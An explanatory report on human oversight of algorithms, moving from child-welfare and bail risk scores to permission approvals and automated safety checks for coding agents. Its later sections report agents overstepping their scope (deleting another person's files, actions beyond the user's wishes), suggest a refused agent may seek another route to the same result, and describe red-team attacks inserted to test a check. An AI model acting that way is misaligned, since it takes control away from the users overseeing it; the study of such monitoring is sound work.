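The comparison is limited because the corrected score is only what the tool would have predicted with the right inputs, not ground truth. Outcomes after the investigations provide some independent support for the comparison. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency accepted more than half for services when the displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. But these outcomes are known only for families the workers chose to investigate, so they can't show how many families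 the workers wrongly left alone.

The fault also did not affect cases at random. In a later paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova could partly predict how wrong a score would be from the features of the case. Reports with scores that were too low may therefore have been more serious in ways that neither score captured, and workers may have responded to that.

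Workers could also have produced much the same pattern without noticing that a score was wrong, by reading the file and ignoring the score. As a group, though, they did not ignore the tool. After it was introduced, they investigated 77% of the reports that qualified for the mandatory flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the rest, down from 61%. Yet they investigated qualifying reports at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared. Fogliato and colleagues point out that most of the reports with a missing flag still displayed a fairly high score, and suggest that the tool may have made workers pay more attention to family history in general.

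One hint of automation bias came from 41 reports where the mandatory flag appeared when it shouldn't have. Workers investigated these more often than similar reports without a flag, and the investigations were less likely to lead to services. With so few cases this could be chance, but the pattern would make sense if having to ask a supervisor discouraged some overrides.

Fogliato and colleagues also compared how often workers investigated reports about Black children and about other children. The last row of the table gives estimates of what would have happened if the tool alone had selected the highest-scoring reports, with the same total number of investigations.

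| Who decided | Reports involving Black children investigated | Other reports investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Tool alone | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

The tool did not narrow the racial gap, but workers' discretion kept it from widening. Workers responded to the score in much the same way whatever the child's race, so the smaller gap came from the other information they used. The table is not enough to determine which gap would be justified, because that depends on how many children in each group were in danger.

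### A randomised trial with hospital records

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial of a similar tool in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings, discussed each new report until they all agreed, and sent an investigator in about 30% of cases. The researchers randomly chose which households' scores the teams could see, and a household kept its assignment if someone reported it again.

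The tool used a family's past contact with social services, but not the new allegation, to predict whether the agency would remove a child from home within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, and a score of 20 meant a 48% chance. Managers encouraged the teams to look at the score but did not require it, and the teams wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

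Grimon and Mills measured harm by linking the children to statewide hospital records. This largely avoids the selective label problem, because hospitals record a child's injury whether or not anyone investigated the family. Random assignment should also have made the two groups of children equally at risk at the start.

Children in the control group later averaged 0.166 hospital visits with an injury. The average was 0.034, or 21%, lower among children whose scores the teams could see. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the result falls just short of the usual 5% threshold. An index combining six signs of possible maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower, which just met the threshold. The share of children in the worst 1% on this index was 60% lower, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. They found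 no clear effect on new reports or removals from home, though the trial was too small to detect even fairly large effects on removals.

The teams achieved this without doing more investigations and without following the scores. High-scoring children were hardly more likely to be investigated than low-scoring ones, with or without the tool. But with the tool, the teams picked different children at a given score. When investigators visited, they found injuries on about 11% of the children chosen with the tool, compared with 6% of those chosen without it. Children the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards if the team had seen the score.

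The change in overrides is clearest for children with the highest score, 20. Among those the teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and about 0.1 above with it. Teams using the tool still decided against investigating many of these children, but they were better at choosing which ones.

Grimon and Mills examined the teams' notes to find out why the tool helped. Teams with the tool more often mentioned siblings and custody, and used more words such as "new" and "prior" that relate an allegation to a family's past. Almost all of the benefit came from complicated reports, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes or talked for at least 15 minutes. The researchers think the score saved workers from piecing together a long history, so they could focus more on what was happening now. This explanation is plausible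 but uncertain, and the researchers can't rule out that any reminder of the family's history would have had the same effect.

### Would the tool have done better alone?

The law did not allow the tool to make decisions by itself, so the trial had no such group. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how children in the control group would have fared if the tool had chosen the 30% with the highest scores. Each child falls into one of four groups:

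| Workers' actual decision | Tool's choice | Estimated harm if the tool had decided |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | Same as observed |
| Leave alone | Leave alone | Same as observed |
| Investigate | Leave alone | Same as observed |
| Leave alone | Investigate | Observed harm minus an assumed benefit |

In the third row, the researchers deliberately favoured the tool by assuming that the children whom workers investigated would have been no worse off without the investigation. For the fourth row, they tried a range of assumed benefits.

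Teams with the tool had slightly better results than even this favourable estimate for the tool alone, as long as one investigation reduced harm by less than a full standard deviation. That limit is generous, since children whom the agency removed from home differed from the others by only about half a standard deviation. But the difference between the teams and the tool alone was small enough to be due to chance. The trial therefore gives fairly direct evidence that workers do better with the tool than without it, and weaker evidence that workers with the tool do better than the tool would alone.

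The fairness estimates more clearly favour keeping the workers. Using the tool alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers investigated without it, with no sign that this would have protected those children better. Without the tool, workers also investigated Black children with low scores far more often than other low-scoring children. Seeing the scores seems to have corrected this, as the rates were similar when workers had the tool. However, only about 170 Black children took part, so that result needs confirmation elsewhere.

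### What workers say about the scores

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of 41 recorded team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced a similar tool. The meetings covered 207 reports, and teams could see scores for a randomly chosen subset of them.

When a score matched the team's view, the workers welcomed it and moved on, and nobody in the transcripts questioned it. They found middling scores useless. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained it away by arguing that the tool gave too much weight to old events, exaggerated particular risks such as parents' drinking, or lacked information about the family's present circumstances. A high score changed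 the team's decision only twice. Across the reports, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant relationship between scores and decisions.

Many of the workers' objections were reasonable, because the tool did not use the new allegation. But the workers also partly misunderstood the tool. Several expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although the tool had no data on those records. A worker who believed this might dismiss a high score as the result of an old conviction when it came from something else. Workers had three hours of training on the tool, and some admitted that they hadn't read the materials.

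These transcripts seem to conflict with the trial by Grimon and Mills, although the scores had little direct relationship with the decisions in either county. The results may differ because the teams saw the scores at different times. In the trial, a team checked the score after hearing the allegation and then deliberated. In Douglas County, workers were supposed to discuss the case and reach an initial view before seeing the score. A score seen before the discussion can change what people talk about, while one seen afterwards can only confirm or contradict their decision. Asking people to answer first is a common remedy for automation bias, but it may also lose some of the benefit of advice. Neither study tested the order, so this is only one possible explanation. The Douglas County recordings also come from the tool's early days, and the workers knew that researchers were watching.

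### Bail judges who override the algorithm

The best-known study of judges' overrides, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), is less favourable. It examined decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the data come from one US city and start in October 2016. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random.

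Random overrides reduce accuracy whenever an algorithm is right more often than not. If it is right in 80 of 100 cases and a judge reverses 20 of its recommendations at random, the judge fixes 4 mistakes on average and creates 16. At least half of the reversed recommendations must be wrong for the overrides not to reduce accuracy, so the judge has to be quite good at finding the errors.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found that these judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the more successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose case reports described aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. They also report that the less successful judges were more likely to jail people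 with an out-of-state address, although the address was a weak predictor of their behavior. The study included only 62 judges, so the findings about the successful ones are based on about six people.

Earlier research on bail suggests that inconsistency is a large part of the problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work by Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained an algorithm and compared it with judges' decisions. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at almost the same rate as those with a 48% risk, and they gave too much weight to the current charge. Much of the judges' unexplained variation from case to case was apparently noise, because a model trained only to imitate their decisions, which leaves that variation out, would have reduced crime more than the judges did.

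Algorithms don't always outperform judges, however. The first randomised trial in a court tested the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points score based on nine factors. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, decisions followed its recommendations about 70% of the time, and showing the recommendations did not significantly change how often the court's decisions were wrong. The recommendations alone were less accurate than the unaided decisions and called for cash bail too often. Grimon and Mills note that this trial involved a single judge. The study by Angelova and colleagues therefore shows that most judges in one city overrode one algorithm badly, but not that judges in general can't correct algorithms.

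### Overrides that widen racial gaps

Even an accurate recommendation can have unequal effects if people override it more often for one group than for another. Kentucky introduced a risk tool for bail partly to release more people before trial. In 2019, the economist Alex Albright found that judges there ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants (summarised in Pruss, 2023, *Ghosting the Machine*). The racial gap in releases grew, and the total number of releases did not rise.

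De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe Albright's findings and add that the gap grew partly because judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often. This can happen even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike, in which case reviewing individual judges for bias would not reveal the gap. Suppose one county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants who qualify for leniency, and its judges follow the tool 80% of the time. Another county has 500 of each, and its judges follow it 50% of the time. Across both counties, 69% of the white defendants and 55% of the Black defendants would benefit from the recommendation.

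Recommendations can also affect decisions without giving judges new information. In a later study of Kentucky, Albright compared cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. A recommendation for leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that it protected judges, because a judge who follows official advice faces milder consequences for a mistake. If so, judges might accept a recommendation they doubt, or reject one they believe if following it offers them too little protection.

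Evidence from other states is mixed. In Virginia, Pruss reports, judges using a risk tool sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. But they departed from the tool in favour of young people, whose sentences would have become longer if judges had followed it. In Maryland, clerical mistakes sometimes produced the wrong recommended sentence, much like the fault in Allegheny County. Fogliato and colleagues describe a study that found judges became more lenient when the recommendation for a violent crime was mistakenly low, but tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high.

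Some judges barely use the scores. Pruss interviewed 23 people in Pennsylvania's courts, including 15 judges, about a sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020, and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it. After years of criticism, the state had reduced the tool's output to a suggestion that the judge seek more information about some defendants. The judges' objections were mostly practical, and even some who supported risk assessment in general found this tool unhelpful. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on courts, and see no sign that judges rely on them too much. In Virginia, the recommendations' influence declined over time.

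### Why overrides may work better in some places

The most important difference between the settings is probably what the decision-maker knows that the algorithm doesn't. In both Allegheny County and the Colorado trial, workers had the new allegation, which matters a great deal and which the tool did not use. The Colorado agency had kept the tool's inputs narrow on purpose, partly to remind workers that their own judgement still mattered. Judges have extra information too, but it mixes useful facts with weak clues such as a defendant's manner in court. The few judges who beat the algorithm seem to have been better at telling the two apart. Extra information therefore helps people only if they know which parts of it predict the outcome.

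Differences in feedback are less likely to explain the results, because feedback is poor in all these settings. A judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime but can never learn that a jailed defendant would have been harmless. This could teach judges to be stricter than necessary. Child-protection workers may learn of a mistake when someone reports the same family again, but a family they left alone often doesn't know about the report. Laboratory studies suggest that better feedback would help. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that untrained people predicted reoffending about as well as an algorithm when they immediately learned whether each answer was right, but did considerably worse in studies that did not tell them.

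Group decisions may explain the Colorado result, since bail judges usually decide alone, but the evidence is mixed. A colleague can object when someone dismisses a score too quickly, as happened in one of the two changed decisions in Douglas County. Grimon and Mills found larger gains in fairness on some measures when teams were bigger, but they did not assign team sizes at random and could not detect a difference in harm. However, individual call workers in Allegheny County corrected many wrong scores, while members of the Douglas County teams often helped one another find reasons to ignore a score.

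Finally, the professionals may have aims other than prediction. A child-protection team has to decide whether another visit would help, which is a different question from how likely the child is to enter foster care. In the Colorado trial, the agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, so another investigation might have added little. State law also required teams to investigate certain allegations whatever the score, and forbade an investigation when the allegation did not amount to abuse or neglect. Counting every departure from the score as an error would therefore make good workers look bad. Judges setting bail have narrower aims, so comparing them with the algorithm is fairer, but the comparison would still underrate a judge who departed from it for a legitimate reason that the researchers did not measure.

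No study has varied these four conditions one at a time. The studies also differ in their algorithms, decisions and methods, so comparing them can suggest where overrides might work but can't show how much each condition matters.

### Laws that rely on discretion

Many laws assume that a person with the final say will protect people from an algorithm's mistakes. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to stay aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these requirements were to apply from 2 August 2026 to many high-risk systems, including some used in policing and the courts.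 In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest.

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such policies can do harm. Of the 41 policy documents he reviewed, including the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight. An agency can satisfy the restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp the output. Discretion often makes decisions worse, because people are bad at judging which outputs are wrong. The usual ingredients of meaningful oversight, such as explanations and warnings against over-reliance, have worked poorly in experiments.

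Green worries mainly that misplaced trust in human oversight may lead an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm it would otherwise have rejected, and that when something goes wrong, the blame will fall on a call worker or judge who had little influence over the system's design. He also sees a contradiction in policies that expect frequent overrides. If an algorithm is so unreliable that people must regularly correct it, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

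In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as they exercised their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green argues that a score serves a purpose only if it changes some decisions, and that those changes can cause the harm the court feared.

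The results from child protection are the best evidence against Green's argument. He knew of the Allegheny study but treated it as an exception. The Colorado trial is harder to dismiss because it randomised access to the tool and measured injuries instead of agreement with a score. Grimon and Mills conclude that human oversight of algorithms can make decisions more effective and fairer. They stress that the workers in the trial knew what the tool left out, had important information of their own, and discussed each case with colleagues.

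That reply doesn't justify a general rule that a human must have the final say. The Colorado workers did well in one carefully designed arrangement, and a legal right to override would not by itself have produced the same result among the bail judges. Article 14's warning about over-reliance also fits the court evidence poorly, since judges tend to override the algorithm often and in the wrong cases. Heeding the warning might lead judges to override more, and most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied would have made more mistakes by doing so.

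Green would keep human oversight, but he proposes that agencies justify each algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public be able to review and reject the plan. The Colorado trial shows that an agency can gather such evidence, but that it takes a lot of time and data. After 17 months, with data on thousands of children and access to a whole state's hospital records, the researchers still could not say with confidence whether the workers did better than the tool would have done alone.

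## Human approval of coding agents' actions

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out software tasks, such as fixing a bug, by editing files and running commands. Some of its actions can do harm that never shows in the finished code, such as deleting a database or sending a password to an outside server. Agents have therefore usually stopped to ask permission before taking such actions. A programmer supervising an agent may have to answer dozens of these requests in an afternoon, whereas a judge or a social worker usually reviews one recommendation per case, with the file at hand.

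OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has one setting that limits what it can do, such as which folders it can write to, and another that determines when it must ask for the user's approval. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files.

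Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a failing test, and the agent requests permission to install a package, run the tests, delete a folder and run the tests again. Nearly all of this is harmless. To judge the deletion, the programmer needs to know what the folder contains and why the agent wants to delete it, but the request may show only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 problem reports the paper examined. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave them too little information.

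People who have to answer many such requests may develop approval fatigue, meaning they stop paying close attention to what they approve. OpenAI attributes uninformed approvals to fatigue, lack of expertise or both. Sending fewer requests could reduce fatigue but wouldn't help someone who can't understand the command.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by 7 August, which suggests that many users were approving by reflex.

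The approval rate alone can't show what share of dangerous requests a user catches. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 requests are dangerous and a user rejects 30, for an approval rate of 97%. Those 30 might include all 5 dangerous requests or none of them. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%, which is a higher rate than that of the users Anthropic describes.

Users' settings are better evidence that many don't want to review each command. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a permission request. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

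Planted errors measure the catch rate directly, because the researcher knows which requests the overseer should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

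Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, a separate AI model that allows or blocks an agent's proposed actions. The totals and overlaps it published give this table:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little protection by reviewing the commands that the check allowed. They refused only 6 of those 116 commands (about 5%), although they might have been more attentive if they had seen fewer requests.

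Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but testers who reached 50 requests may also have differed from the rest, for instance by clicking faster. Even the early rate was low, so fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the failure.

Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the check refused in this test, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In the March evaluation, an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, and people would probably miss subtler ones more often. But the testers had no work of their own to lose,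 so they may have been less careful than developers protecting a real project.

It is also unclear how much the testers knew about programming. Anthropic's text calls them professional testers, but a chart caption quoted in Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) calls them developers.

Anthropic had an interest in the result. It published the test while making the automated check the default for most subscribers, and it says business customers who adopted the check produce about 25% more proposed code changes. Willison finds it plausible that the check is safer than constant approvals, but notes that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the check protects agents from malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

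Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurred across all sessions.

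### What independent tests found

People caught far more planted errors in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Of the 18 actions it proposed, 7 went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaches and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required.

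Several differences could explain why this catch rate is so much higher than 13.6%. Each request described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved. There were only 18 actions, and overreaches were common, so participants had reason to keep looking for them. But some approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they welcomed the help.

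In another version, an AI model handled some actions itself and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven overreaches, yet participants blocked only 53.9% of them. A check that detects every overreach can therefore still let almost half of them happen if a person makes the final decision.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated checks in three coding agents. The researchers had the agents carry out 128 routine tasks, such as restarting services and deleting old files, and recorded what each agent tried to do and whether its check allowed it. The checks approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Each check judged a different set of actions, and Claude Code's figure is based on only 24 actions, so the results can't be used to rank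 the products.

In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files from a certain range of tickets. The agent tried to delete another person's files, and the check approved this because the request was not limited to the user's own files. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rule to each request, the checks approved 8–26% of out-of-scope actions, down from 67–92%, and blocked fewer legitimate ones. Using a stronger model for the check did not reliably help.

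These results are compatible with Anthropic's 89%. A check can identify wiping a disk as dangerous without any information about the user's wishes, but it needs that information to determine whose files the user meant. Similarly, in most of the misses Anthropic examined in its March evaluation, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

Users know what they meant, but may not put it into a useful rule. Yang and colleagues wrote their rules from the benchmark's answers, which users don't have. A third group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, which put most decisions off until the agent acted. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreaches, and most of the rest went ahead because a participant approved them.

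### Judging plans and judging commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. This may be because people are better at judging plans. A plan relates what the agent intends to do to the user's goal, and the user sees it before the work starts, when changing direction is easy. A command is one step towards that goal, and the user may no longer remember why the agent needs it.

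The gap doesn't prove this, just as a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. Plans may contain more that users want to change, and a user can reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach. Anthropic reported a test with planted dangerous commands but none with planted flaws in plans, so nobody knows how the two catch rates compare.

Developers' own accounts suggest that they pay more attention to an agent's overall direction than to its individual actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of these, 65% said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky command. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Knowing about the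 risks did not seem to prevent this. Developers who were aware of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who were not (70% against 43%), even after adjustment for how much they used agents.

Developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve several risky kinds of action without careful review, perhaps because they had something concrete to check. The survey relied on self-reports and can't show what caused the differences.

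Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that agents let users specify whether they are rejecting a single command or the whole approach behind it, because an agent that is refused permission to delete a folder, for example, might otherwise look for another way to remove the same files. They also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

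Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some idea of what people need to know to steer an agent. It used AI models to classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work.

The models also rated each user's expertise in the task at hand, which is different from skill at programming. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow and notice the case it gets wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, the outcomes for comparable work were:

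| Outcome of troubled sessions | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Success with firm evidence, such as passing tests | 4% | 15% |
| At least partial success | 60% | about 80% |

Novices also abandoned 19% of troubled sessions with no code produced, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Intermediate users reached partial success about as often as experts, so most of the benefit came with moderate knowledge.

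This finding fits the premise that an overseer must recognise an error before correcting it, but the link between expertise and success is partly built into how the study rated expertise. One sign of expertise was that the user tended to correct Claude rather than be corrected by it, so a user who got a failing session back on track could be rated more expert for that reason. AI models also judged success from the same transcripts, and Anthropic could not see whether the code worked later. The study did not test whether experts are better at spotting a dangerous command.

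An agent may also not follow the plan that a person approved. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at one technology company. Many assumed that the agent had done what the plan described, and they rarely watched it work. A fuller record may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people missed small but consequential errors when they had to read a long list of an agent's actions.

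### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems grow because companies design agents in ways that make users worse at overseeing them the longer they do it. The user has to pursue their own goal and monitor the agent at the same time, while the agent produces plans, explanations and tool results faster than anyone can read them. The user starts to rely on shortcuts and, as Bainbridge warned, gets out of practice.

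They propose several changes to the agents themselves:

- At important moments, the agent would make the user think before approving, for example by asking what assumption the approval rests on.
- It would finish a logical unit of work and present the changes together, so that the user could judge related actions in context.
- Software would check whatever doesn't need human judgement.

Employers would schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly work without AI. They would also plant known errors in the agent's output and give anyone who missed too many a rest or more training. The person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from its approval. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well without overseeing any better.

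One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas with an agent the user must authorise actions while a long plan is still unfolding. This explains why the task is harder, but not why people couldn't learn it. Users do seem to change their methods with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer steps individually but interrupt the agent more often. It is unknown whether they interrupt at the right moments.

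Anthropic's test supports part of the argument, since testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. It doesn't show that skill declines over months, which Mitchell and colleagues infer mainly from studies of other kinds of work and from users' own accounts. It also suggests that breaks and rotation would not be enough, because even if rest restored every tester to the early-session rate, they would still have missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Better approval requests might help more. Yan's participants saw plain descriptions of each action and caught most overreaches, but no study has compared plain descriptions with raw commands on the same coding tasks.

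The case for automating routine approvals is therefore strong, because an automated check doesn't tire. In Anthropic's test, it blocked about as many dangerous commands late in a session as early on. Mitchell and colleagues also want automated checks, as a supplement to human review. The disagreement is about whether people should still see the actions that the check allows. Asking people to approve each one would again give them too many requests, but having them review actions in batches afterwards might not, at least for actions that can be undone.

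### Who corrects the automated check

Users can correct only some of the check's mistakes. When it blocks an action in Claude Code, the agent looks for another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a Codex user can approve one exact action that the check blocked, but the check may block it again.

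Users easily notice a wrongly blocked action because it interrupts their work, but they may never learn of a wrongly allowed one, which runs without human approval. Automated verifiers have the same blind spot. Users would complain mostly about blocks, so a company that adjusted its check in response could make it too permissive.

Anthropic built its set of 52 real overreaching actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. If people stop reviewing actions one by one, they will refuse fewer, and developers will lose some of the examples they need to test the check.

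Developers and outside testers can replace part of this supply by deliberately attacking the check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, applied planted-error testing to the check instead of the person by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen its check, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. But such tests cover only the failures that someone thought to plant, so people also need to examine a random sample of the actions the check allowed. The rule that Mitchell and colleagues propose for human overseers would also be useful here, because the company that sells the agent benefits when its own check lets the work continue.

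Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If the check handles everything else, those reviews will be rare and the people doing them may be out of practice. An employer could test whether they are by occasionally planting a harmful change for them to catch.
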